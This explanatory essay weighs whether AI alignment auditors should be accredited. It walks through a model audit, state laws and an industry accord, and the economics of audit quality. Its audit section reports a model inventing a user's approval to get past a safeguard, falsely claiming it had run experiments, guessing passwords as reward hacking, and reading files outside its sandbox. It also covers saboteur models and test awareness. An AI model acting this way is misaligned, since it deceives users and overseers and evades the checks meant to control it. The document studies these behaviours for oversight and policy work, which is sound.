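# Whether to accredit AI alignment auditors before their methods are proven

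## Alignment audits and what it would mean to accredit the people who do them

An alignment audit is a structured investigation of whether an AI model has goals or tendencies that its developers did not intend. Auditors usually examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, before release. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text and then by trial and reward, and neither step lets them specify a model's goals directly. A model may therefore learn to lie about its work, get around restrictions or, most worrying to researchers, behave well only while it seems to be under test.

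Alignment auditing is a young practice. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the company's audit of Claude Opus 4, its 2025 model, as "a systematic investigation into the model's alignment-relevant propensities". The resulting 30-page assessment was the industry's first comprehensive one of alignment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Laws and company pledges now call for outside auditors, and people disagree about whether to accredit them before it is settled how well their methods work.

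### One audit from start to finish

The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to nearly fifty pages. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model. Anthropic has since released a newer model, but the September document is detailed enough for readers to follow the assessment stage by stage.

The auditors first asked whether the model showed behaviours such as lying, reward hacking (earning a training reward by means the developers did not intend) or trying to escape its sandbox, the closed computing environment in which it runs. They also asked whether the model could undermine the audit itself, for instance by recognising that it was being tested. Most inspectors don't have this second worry, because the things they inspect, such as bridges, don't behave differently under inspection.

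Anthropic's own staff did most of the work and had far more access than an outsider would. They could examine snapshots from different points in training, a version without safeguards, logs of internal use, records of training episodes and the numerical activity inside the network. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested the same model's ability to automate AI research, which is a question of capability, not alignment. It had API access for ten business days, with the model's written reasoning visible. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one employee. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

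Some of the evidence came from ordinary work during pilot use inside the company, where an automated monitor read the traffic. In fewer than 0.01% of outputs, it flagged the model for getting around a restriction to finish a task. In one case, a destructive operation needed the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quote from the user approving it. The monitor found no overtly malicious acts and no long-running deception.

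The auditors also reviewed the training itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success, so a badly built task can teach a bad habit. Some of Anthropic's computer-use tasks showed a login screen but gave no password, which rewarded guessing. In a new test, using environments that had not shown this flaw, every production Claude model still tried to guess credentials in every run. The company then examined all its computer-use environments, judged that around half encouraged cheating or left room for it, and withdrew those from future training until it could repair them.

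Behavioural tests put a model into a prepared situation and score what it does. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), by outside researchers, reports tests of 24 models in 904 scenarios, covering 37 behaviours in categories from honesty to scheming. Fixed scenarios are easy to repeat but don't allow follow-up questions after an odd answer. For a broader picture, Anthropic ran an automated audit, in which one AI model questions another. An investigator model received one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and made up what the scenario needed, such as a user, tools or instructions from a business. It could rewind a conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scored the transcript on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving users or accepting unverifiable claims of permission. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each model under study. An earlier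 model, Claude Mythos 5, was the judge and also one of the two investigators. The scores depend on the mix of scenarios, so a 2 out of 10 has no fixed meaning and the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

Besides what the model did and wrote, the auditors examined its internal activity with a natural language autoencoder, which converts the network's activity at one point in a text into a description in words. A Claude-based investigator searched for places where the description conflicted with the model's output. In one coding session, the model reported that its second strategy won "in my runs", but the description at those words indicated that no run had taken place. Anthropic applied the tool to transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early snapshot of the model, and it helped more with interpreting known problems than with finding new ones.

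The audit had no pass mark. People read hundreds of transcripts, and Anthropic compared the results with those for earlier models. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic judged the overall risk of misalignment in its models causing a catastrophe to be "low". Before August 2026 it had said "very low". It raised the rating after incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain, though it believed its arguments probably still supported "very low".

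An experiment shows more clearly how much an audit can depend on one person's reading. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a light version of Anthropic's audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. A researcher then had two hours to estimate the probability that each model was a saboteur. The researcher classified all five correctly, largely by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, whereas the automated auditor alone had singled out only one of the three saboteurs.

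The last stage is the report, in which Anthropic lists what the audit may have missed, including very long tasks, several models working together, languages other than English and artificial settings that a model might recognise. It also discloses that an outside partner, not its own tests, caught the model reading files outside a sandbox in one of thousands of trials. Before publication, the company had Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal staff discussions. It printed the model's opinion, which was favourable about the draft's accuracy but expressed reservations about its omissions. The report leaves out two further observations by outside partners because describing them required a third party's approval. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format for such context, so that readers learn how an audit was conducted as well as about the model.

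### How a compliance audit differs

A compliance auditor checks whether a company does what a law or its own published safety framework requires. If the framework requires a test for sabotage before each release, the auditor checks that the test took place, that the right people saw the result and that they acted on it. An alignment auditor tries to find out whether the model would commit sabotage. A company can therefore pass a compliance audit with a dangerous model if its framework requires only weak tests, or fail one with a harmless model because it kept bad records.

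The word "audit" often covers both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as work in which outsiders with extensive access to confidential information rigorously check whether what a developer claims about safety and security is true, and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. This covers unintended model behaviour as well as misuse, information security and company decision-making. The paper proposes four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, with auditors taking less on the company's word at each higher level. It places the best current practice at AAL-1 and describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. Apollo Research's older *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* divides the field into audits of AI systems, training design, deployment, security and governance. Alignment audits belong under systems and partly under training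 design, while most compliance work belongs under security and governance.

A published model specification, in which a developer describes how its model should behave, can make an alignment audit resemble a compliance audit, because the auditor can ask whether the model follows the document. But someone still has to find out what the model does when it matters. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* separates evidence from a model's behaviour from evidence about the developer's processes, finds significant gaps in both, and leaves open how to evaluate adherence.

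### Who does the work

Developers do most alignment auditing themselves. Anthropic has staff who assess each new model, and it also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team. The team's leader explains in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that the company's safety policy includes a mandate for internal review. For an earlier risk report, Anthropic gave this team and METR unpublished evidence. In written reviews, both endorsed the company's risk estimate but questioned some of the argument behind it.

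Among governments, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has gone furthest in testing alignment itself. It tested three Anthropic models, one of them before release, in simulations where the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Independent research organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research form another group. Commercial assurance firms are only starting to enter the field. Brundage's co-authors include employees of UL Solutions, a product-testing company, and of the AI Underwriting Company, which suggests interest but doesn't show that either firm audits models for hidden goals.

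These outsiders do different jobs. Buck, a researcher at Redwood writing on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. METR and AISI generate facts when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. METR also reviews developers' risk reports, which means analysing evidence that mostly came from the developer. Buck thinks the two jobs probably need very different skills and doubts that one organisation should always do both. If Buck is right, a single qualification for "alignment auditors" would cover people who could not do each other's work.

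Nobody needs a licence to audit AI alignment. Auditors come from machine-learning research, software engineering and security testing, often after a fellowship or a published project, and employers judge them on what they have built or written. For an outside organisation, the main barrier is access. Developers usually grant it through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, as Brundage and colleagues point out. A developer's consent therefore already works as an informal credential, issued by the company being audited. Demand for audits is rising. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits and OpenAI with strong external testing.

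### What could receive a credential, and of what type

A formal credential could go to a person, a firm, a method or a model. A person's credential would certify skill in designing scenarios, reading transcripts and distinguishing real findings from artifacts of the test. A firm's would cover its independence, its handling of secrets and its procedures. Brundage and colleagues want rules on these matters, including disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. Certifying a method would require measuring its sensitivity (the share of truly misaligned models it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound models it flags). A model's certificate would show buyers and regulators that the system meets some standard of alignment, but it would become outdated as the system changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion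 can become misleading within days or weeks.

A credential for one of these does not cover the others. In the Mythos 5.1 audit, AI models asked the questions and did the first scoring, so certifying the staff in charge would have left much of the instrument unexamined. A well-tested instrument is not enough either if a careless auditor never opens the transcripts that contain the decisive evidence.

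Credentials also differ in type.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Formal recognition by an authoritative body that an organisation is competent to audit, test or certify | The United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredits testing laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Certification | A formal statement that a person, process or product meets a set standard | ISACA, a professional association, certifies information-systems auditors who pass its exam and have enough work experience |
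| Registration | Entry on an official list, which may require disclosure and good conduct without any test of skill | Larger US investment advisers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission; one that mentions this in its client brochure must add that it implies no particular skill or training |
| Licensing | Legal permission, without which the work is unlawful | US states license public accountants and reserve the auditing of company accounts for them |

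A government could open a register of alignment auditors now, since it would need only a form, some rules of conduct and someone to enforce them. Accreditation demands more, because under ISO/IEC 17025 a laboratory must validate any test method it developed itself by showing that the method is fit for its intended use. A licence gives the people who pass a test the exclusive legal right to do the work, whether or not the test is any good.

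### A preparadigmatic field

Whether alignment auditing has methods ready for that kind of validation depends on how mature the underlying science is, and some researchers describe it as preparadigmatic. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) for an achievement so convincing that a whole community takes its problems, tools and idea of a good solution from it. Researchers who share a paradigm can build on each other's results without re-arguing the foundations. Before a field has one, rival schools each start from scratch, and almost any fact may seem relevant because they do not agree on which facts matter.

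One of Kuhn's examples is electricity in the early eighteenth century. Some experimenters took attraction and friction to be the basic phenomena, others gave repulsion equal standing, and a third group started from conduction. They were capable and did real experiments, but their results amounted to little until Benjamin Franklin's theory gave most of them a common programme. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn softened this account, allowing that the early schools had paradigms of a sort and that what changes as a field matures is the kind of paradigm it has.

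People who apply the word to alignment see a similar disagreement over concepts (what it means for a model to have a goal), methods and, above all, proof. AISI calls evaluations for misalignment "still nascent" because finding out whether a model will misbehave is much harder than finding out what it can do. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its caveats to make clear that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on LessWrong, still finds several of the claims about the model's alignment unjustified. Anthropic reported that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, its November 2026 model, showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,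 2026) objects that the company hardly estimates the direction or size of that effect. Careful readers can accept every number in such a report and still disagree about whether the model is safe.

The label can be taken too far. Researchers, including Treutlein and colleagues, now plant hidden behaviours in models and test whether auditors find them. A shared exercise with known answers is close to what Kuhn meant by exemplary problems. It is still disputed whether auditors who find planted faults can also find faults that arise on their own, particularly in a model that conceals them.

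That dispute matters far more for some credentials than for others. A register of firms that disclose who pays them requires no theory of hidden goals, while certifying that a model is aligned requires a nearly complete one. Whether governments should accredit alignment auditors is therefore too broad a question to answer. Anyone proposing accreditation has to specify the type of credential, whether a person, firm, method or model would hold it, what standard the holder must meet, and whether it should begin now or only once some named piece of evidence is available.

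## What laws and company pledges already require of auditors

Three American state laws from 2026 and a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies cover outside auditors of AI. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California will keep a compulsory register of auditors under one law and officially recognise some auditors as experts under another. The companies in the accord have agreed to hire auditors before the end of 2026. Only California's recognition scheme resembles accreditation, and no developer has to use the auditors it recognises.

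### Illinois: a yearly compliance audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It requires "large frontier developers" to retain a third party for an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California and New York regulate the same developers in much the same way, but neither requires an audit, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

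The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section requires a large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. Section 10 also covers the report that a developer publishes with each new model, and it forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The required audit need not cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, because these are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly than the Act does, as covering the developer's obligations under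 the Act in general.

The Act covers alignment indirectly. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", so a company's framework must address loss of control, but the company decides how. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and must also assess its internal controls in detail. The Act doesn't specify whether that means confirming that a control exists or judging whether it works, and for an alignment test the second task is far harder.

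The Act separately mentions third-party evaluators. A framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and the report on a new model must summarise how far such evaluators took part. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research would normally fall into this group, since they examine models more than corporate procedures. But the Act sets no standard of competence or independence for them. California and New York have equivalent wording, which Latham & Watkins read as leaving the policy to the developer rather than requiring an audit. Illinois therefore prescribes qualifications for compliance auditors but not for people who look for hidden goals in models.

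Even for compliance auditors, the requirements are loose. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but nobody on the team has to pass an exam or hold a certificate. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing, that phrase refers to an established body of rules. Frontier AI has nothing comparable yet, so the first auditors will have much freedom to decide what the phrase means.

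The rules on independence are firmer. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The report must name the people who did the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest. The Act imposes no waiting period on staff who move between the developer and the auditor.

Illinois officials do not approve, register or accredit auditors. The developer picks the firm and decides, at least at first, whether it is competent. If a developer fails to have the required audit, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Attorney General could presumably also argue that an audit by an unqualified firm doesn't count. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

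Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of candidates. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence that the Act requires. The firm advises developers to start looking now and to consider whether others, such as cybersecurity auditors, could acquire the missing expertise by 2028. Developers who take this advice will have a large influence on the profession before any regulator does.

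Auditors will have a legal right to see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The developer may forbid copying, restrict notes and require auditors to read the documents on its premises. An auditor who wanted to run tests on a model would have to argue that the model is one of these materials. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report has to describe the audit's methodology, so readers should be able to compare different audit firms' methods from the first year.

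### California's register

California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulates the auditors themselves. The final text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public AI Auditor Registry. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registration is therefore legally required to do the work, as a licence would be, but it is easy to get. Applicants take no exam, and the law sets no level of skill below which the agency must refuse them.

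Applicants mostly supply information, including a business name, contact details, the California laws under which they audit, any certifications or accreditations they hold and a description of their services in at most 500 words. They must also submit a standard operating procedure that names the standards they apply and gives "the basis for any claims" they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their protocols. An auditor who had tested a method on planted-objective models (models deliberately trained to have a hidden goal) could report the results there. But auditors must give a basis only for the claims they choose to make, so a firm that makes no claims about validity can register just as easily. Auditors may also redact trade secrets.

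The law's rule on method is also conditional. Registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" appropriate to the system to the extent that such standards are available, so the rule has no effect where there are none. The people on an audit must collectively have the knowledge and abilities to do it competently, including any specialised expertise the subject requires. The auditor decides whether they do, and the agency may not learn of a bad decision unless someone files a misconduct report.

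Most of the detailed requirements are about auditors' conduct. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and may not audit work that it materially designed or operated for the client. A person who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months may not work on the audit. Earlier versions of the law also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are taking part in the audit.

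Each audit report must state what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. This is useful in alignment work, where an auditor may have seen only one version of a model or had only a few days with it. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

Licensed accountants must register like other auditors, but they satisfy the rules on reports and conduct if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards include a general duty of professional competence, but an accounting licence is little evidence that its holder can recognise a deceptive model. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates. The agency can remove other auditors from the register after giving them notice and a chance to correct the problem, and it can refer cases to the Attorney General.

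Auditors must display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits. The agency must state prominently on its website that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state.

### What "covered audit" includes

The final text of California's AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs around its AI to comply with state law, and these can include voluntary audits. An earlier version, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, covered only audits that a state statute required an independent third party to perform. California has no such requirement for frontier developers, so under the earlier wording the register would have governed few frontier audits.

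Most alignment audits fall outside the plain meaning of the words. A researcher who questions a model to find out whether it lies is studying the model's behaviour, not a company's controls. METR's test of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research would probably not have needed a registered auditor either.

But the boundary is unclear. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Suppose a framework includes an automated monitor for sabotage, and the developer hires an outside group to measure how often sabotage gets past it. The monitor is an internal control that the company arguably needs to comply with state law, so this looks like a covered audit. Yet the group's work might be technically almost identical to an alignment audit that needs no registration. A review of a developer's risk report, which METR also does,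 could fall on either side, depending on how much of it concerns safeguards.

The ban on unregistered work also applies to any "person", so read literally, it could cover a company's own internal auditors, even though the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses systems on behalf of a third party. The Government Operations Agency could clarify this by regulation. It may also set further professional standards, including standards of competence, so it could add a test of skill without a new law.

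### California's independent verification organisations

Newsom signed SB 813 on the same day as AB 1405, though some commentary still treats SB 813 as a failed bill. It provides for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that the Government Operations Agency designates as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying metrics and methodologies for doing so. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements and criteria, but sets no deadline for designating any IVOs.

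SB 813 sets up what is in substance accreditation, because a public authority recognises an organisation's competence. AB 1405 requires the state to disclaim any endorsement of the auditors on its register. SB 813's equivalent disclaimer covers AI systems and models but not the independent verification organisations (IVOs), whose expertise the state will in effect vouch for.

The statute gives the agency very little guidance on how to recognise expertise. Applicants must document their qualifications and list the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with sufficient technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses, but it doesn't have to find out whether a proposed method works. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence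 Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney's office described the law as creating requirements to ensure that IVOs use "credible methodologies". The statute itself contains no such requirements, though the agency may well write them.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, had pointed this out in a letter to McNerney two weeks before the signing. Applicants did not have to show a minimum of experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation under a recognised scheme or independent validation of their methods. The alliance opposed the whole bill, so it had reason to look for faults, but it was right on this point, and the final text has none of these requirements either.

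An earlier version of the bill would have had the state publish an "advanced safety standard" for AI systems that went well beyond minimum compliance and achieved demonstrable results, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments on 24 August removed the state's task of developing such standards, along with a proposed commission on AI safety. The agency must now convene working groups to help identify existing standards and develop criteria for IVOs. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so employees of the companies being assessed will have a say in the criteria for their assessors.

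An alignment auditor might qualify as an IVO. The definitions make this unclear, because they describe an IVO as a type of AI auditor and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, which are about compliance. But a later clause says an IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law to register. The required expertise is in the risks posed by a model, so an organisation that specialises in finding hidden goals in models could reasonably apply. The agency could test it by asking it to find goals that others had planted, though the law doesn't require this.

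An IVO's designation has no fixed term. The IVO must report every year on its standards, methodologies and funding, and the agency must have procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses, misrepresentation and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's competence. If an IVO passed a model that later turned out to be dangerous, the agency could presumably act on the competence ground, but it would need to know roughly how many failures to expect from a competent auditor.

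Other legislatures are more tentative. Connecticut has chosen to pilot IVOs, and Virginia has chosen to study them (HB 797). The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

### What survived of the liability protection

SB 813 began with a much stronger incentive for developers. In one version of the bill recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The presumption was rebuttable, so the injured person could still win with enough evidence against it.

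The final law drops the presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that someone has performed an audit in accordance with a standard "identified" under the law is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This provision doesn't mention the audit's result or require the auditor to be an IVO. The law also creates no liability solely for failing to comply with a standard.

The Business Software Alliance objected that nobody could tell which standards would count, because the bill didn't say who would identify them or how. It also worried that companies would feel compelled to buy supposedly voluntary audits to protect themselves in court. The final text doesn't resolve either point. However, evidence that a court may consider is worth much less to a developer than a presumption in its favour, and any argument that credentials help in court has to start from this weaker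 provision.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls too. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

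The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They added that the companies were already doing some of what it contains, or had promised to, and that some experts criticised its wording as vague. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Illinois will let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own Act if the federal audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A voluntary accord would hardly meet that condition.

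The accord is loose, but its auditors are to assess whether a company's controls work, which is a harder task than the Illinois Act clearly sets. If those controls include monitoring for alignment, the auditor must know how often the monitoring misses a misaligned model. Inspecting records cannot provide that figure. The auditor needs trials with models whose faults the auditor already knows, or some other evidence that the method is valid.

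The accord originally had no dates, but Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

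The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they could use to judge the controls, and the companies themselves will write those standards. The published list of deadlines has no criteria for who qualifies as an external auditor, and neither Mascellino nor Rugaber and colleagues report any in the accord beyond independence. A large accounting firm, a cybersecurity company or a non-profit like METR could all qualify. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet decided how to do the work.

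### What the texts leave to others

| Instrument | Who must have an audit | What the auditor examines | Who may audit | Skill and method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Compliance with section 10, including the company's own framework, and internal controls | A third party with no financial ties to the developer | "Demonstrated competence" and generally accepted auditing standards; no state approval | From 1 January 2028 |
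| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law | Registered auditors only | No exam; a competent team; recognised standards where available | From 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Risks of AI systems and models | Any auditor, some of whom the state may designate as IVOs | Expertise, under criteria that the agency has yet to publish; applicants propose their own methods | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
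| White House Accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Whether internal controls work, including those for alignment | An independent external auditor or evaluator | No reported requirement | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

Lawmakers have largely settled their rules on auditors' independence but have been much less definite about skill. All three state laws let a developer pay its auditors but try to keep other financial ties from affecting the result. Lawmakers could write these rules without a theory of hidden goals. Illinois and California both use the word "competence", but neither has set an exam, a minimum record or a maximum error rate for auditors.

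None of these laws or pledges prescribes a method for an alignment audit or provides for certifying that a model is aligned. This means the states avoid writing today's techniques into law. It also means a developer could use an untested method, and a registered auditor could apply one, as long as the auditor was independent and the report was candid about its limits.

In California, the Government Operations Agency will decide what expertise an IVO needs and whether its methods require validation. It will also decide, through regulations, how close an alignment audit may come to a company's controls before the auditor has to register. Illinois has given no agency the task of setting standards for auditors, so developers will decide first which standards to apply, and the Attorney General and the courts can disagree later. Under the accord, the six companies decide which standards to apply.

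Developers could hire their auditors for the first round of Illinois audits before any state has designated any auditors, which makes the companies' early choices more important. The California agency's criteria for IVOs are due on the same day that the Illinois audit duty begins, and the register may not open until a year later.

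## The case for accrediting auditors now

The case for accrediting auditors now starts from the White House Accord, whose signatories have promised to hire external auditors soon, although nobody has defined a qualified one. Brundage and colleagues, who make the fullest case, agree that audit practices are immature. But audits will happen anyway, and the alternative to an imperfect standard for auditors is no standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment under the accord with audits of very different rigour. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

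Supporters expect a credential to stop cheap, lenient auditors from driving careful ones out of the market, make auditors answerable for their conduct, and give courts, insurers and regulators a reason to rely on an audit report.

### A floor under quality

A company that pays for an alignment audit can't easily tell whether it got a good one. If the auditor reports no hidden goals, either the model has none or the auditor missed them, and the report may look the same in both cases. The company may not learn which is true for years, if ever. Economists call something a "credence good" if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it.

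The economic argument goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which is about used cars. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but the buyer doesn't, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The share of lemons on the market then rises, and buyers offer even less.

The same reasoning works for audits, with Akerlof's proportions and invented prices. Suppose that better audits cost more to carry out, and that the cost ranges evenly across firms from almost nothing to $3 million. Suppose also that every audit is worth one and a half times its cost to a client who can recognise its quality. All of these audits are then worth buying. But if clients can't tell them apart, the market collapses:

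1. Clients offer $2 million per audit. Firms whose audits cost more than that decline.
2. The remaining audits cost $1 million on average, so they are worth $1.5 million on average. Clients are overpaying.
3. Clients cut their offer to $1.5 million. More of the careful firms leave, and the average value falls to about $1.1 million.
4. At any price, the audits on offer are worth only three quarters of that price on average. The offers keep falling until nobody sells an audit.

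Nobody in this example has to cheat. Akerlof argues that if some firms also misrepresent their work, the harm includes the honest business they drive out as well as the losses of the clients they deceive. If the law requires an audit, clients can't leave the market, so it instead settles near the cheapest audit that the authorities will accept.

Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee helps only if someone notices the defect, and a brand name helps because disappointed customers can stop buying. Both work badly for a product whose failures stay hidden. A licence or other credential doesn't depend on the buyer discovering a failure, so the case for credentials is stronger for alignment audits than for used cars.

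The economist Hayne Leland found in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) that a minimum quality standard raises welfare in a number of cases, though it is generally not the ideal solution. As the blog Healthcare Economist explains his model, a minimum standard removes the worst sellers, which raises average quality. Buyers are then willing to pay more, and the higher price brings back better sellers who had stayed away. If buyers have no information about individual sellers, introducing a low standard always helps in Leland's model. If the standard keeps rising, the loss of sellers eventually outweighs the gain in quality.

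The table shows the invented audit market under a minimum standard, assuming that clients have enough money to buy. The last column compares the clients' and auditors' combined gains with what they would be if clients could recognise quality perfectly.

| Cheapest audit that meets the standard | Audits that clients buy | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| No standard | None | 0% |
| $0.5 million | Those costing $0.5 million to $1.5 million | 22% |
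| $1 million | Those costing $1 million to $3 million | 89% |
| $2 million | Those costing $2 million to $3 million | 56% |

With a $1 million standard, the average audit costs $2 million and is worth $3 million, enough to keep even the most expensive firm in business. Halving the standard leaves too many weak firms for the best ones to survive, while doubling it excludes many firms whose work is worth buying.

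Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, want policymakers to set minimum requirements for auditors' training and credentials. Some auditors want rules too. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects the public and keeps competitors from undercutting careful auditors. Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, asks for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of audit quality.

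Both firms sell this kind of work and could gain from rules that exclude competitors. Several of Brundage's co-authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI models. The argument could still be right, since careful firms would be the first to complain in a lemons market, but their interest is a good reason not to let them write the standard alone. Leland found that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. In AI, established audit firms might also build the standard around work they already do, such as checking management procedures, and exclude researchers who are better at finding hidden goals.

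Economists disagree about whether a lemons market justifies a minimum standard. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agrees with Leland that lemons markets are a general phenomenon but denies that this alone justifies licensing. Leland assumes that better sellers give up more by staying in the market. Metzger finds that if they give up less, licensing is no longer always desirable. Alignment auditing could fit either assumption. The best auditors could probably earn far more at a developer, which fits Leland's assumption, but some work for non-profits because they care about the problem, and low prices for audits may not drive them away.

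The Stanford economist Jonathan Berk has a different objection. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) that markets already adjust to charlatans through lower prices, while standards that force charlatans out reduce competition and raise prices. Cox and Foster, also writing for the Federal Trade Commission, found that licensing often does raise prices. But Berk's argument is weaker for alignment audits, because a developer that buys a weak audit pays less while other people bear much of the risk.

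The most serious difficulty with the example is its assumption that the accreditor can recognise quality. Suppose instead that its exam has nothing to do with finding hidden goals, and that good and bad firms are equally likely to pass. Accredited firms would then be no better on average than the rest, and their market would collapse as before, but only after everyone had paid for the exam. A real exam would be more useful. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, a researcher found the saboteurs largely by reading the right transcripts, and an examiner could check whether candidates do this well. But the experiment involved only one researcher and five models, which is little evidence for where to set a pass mark.

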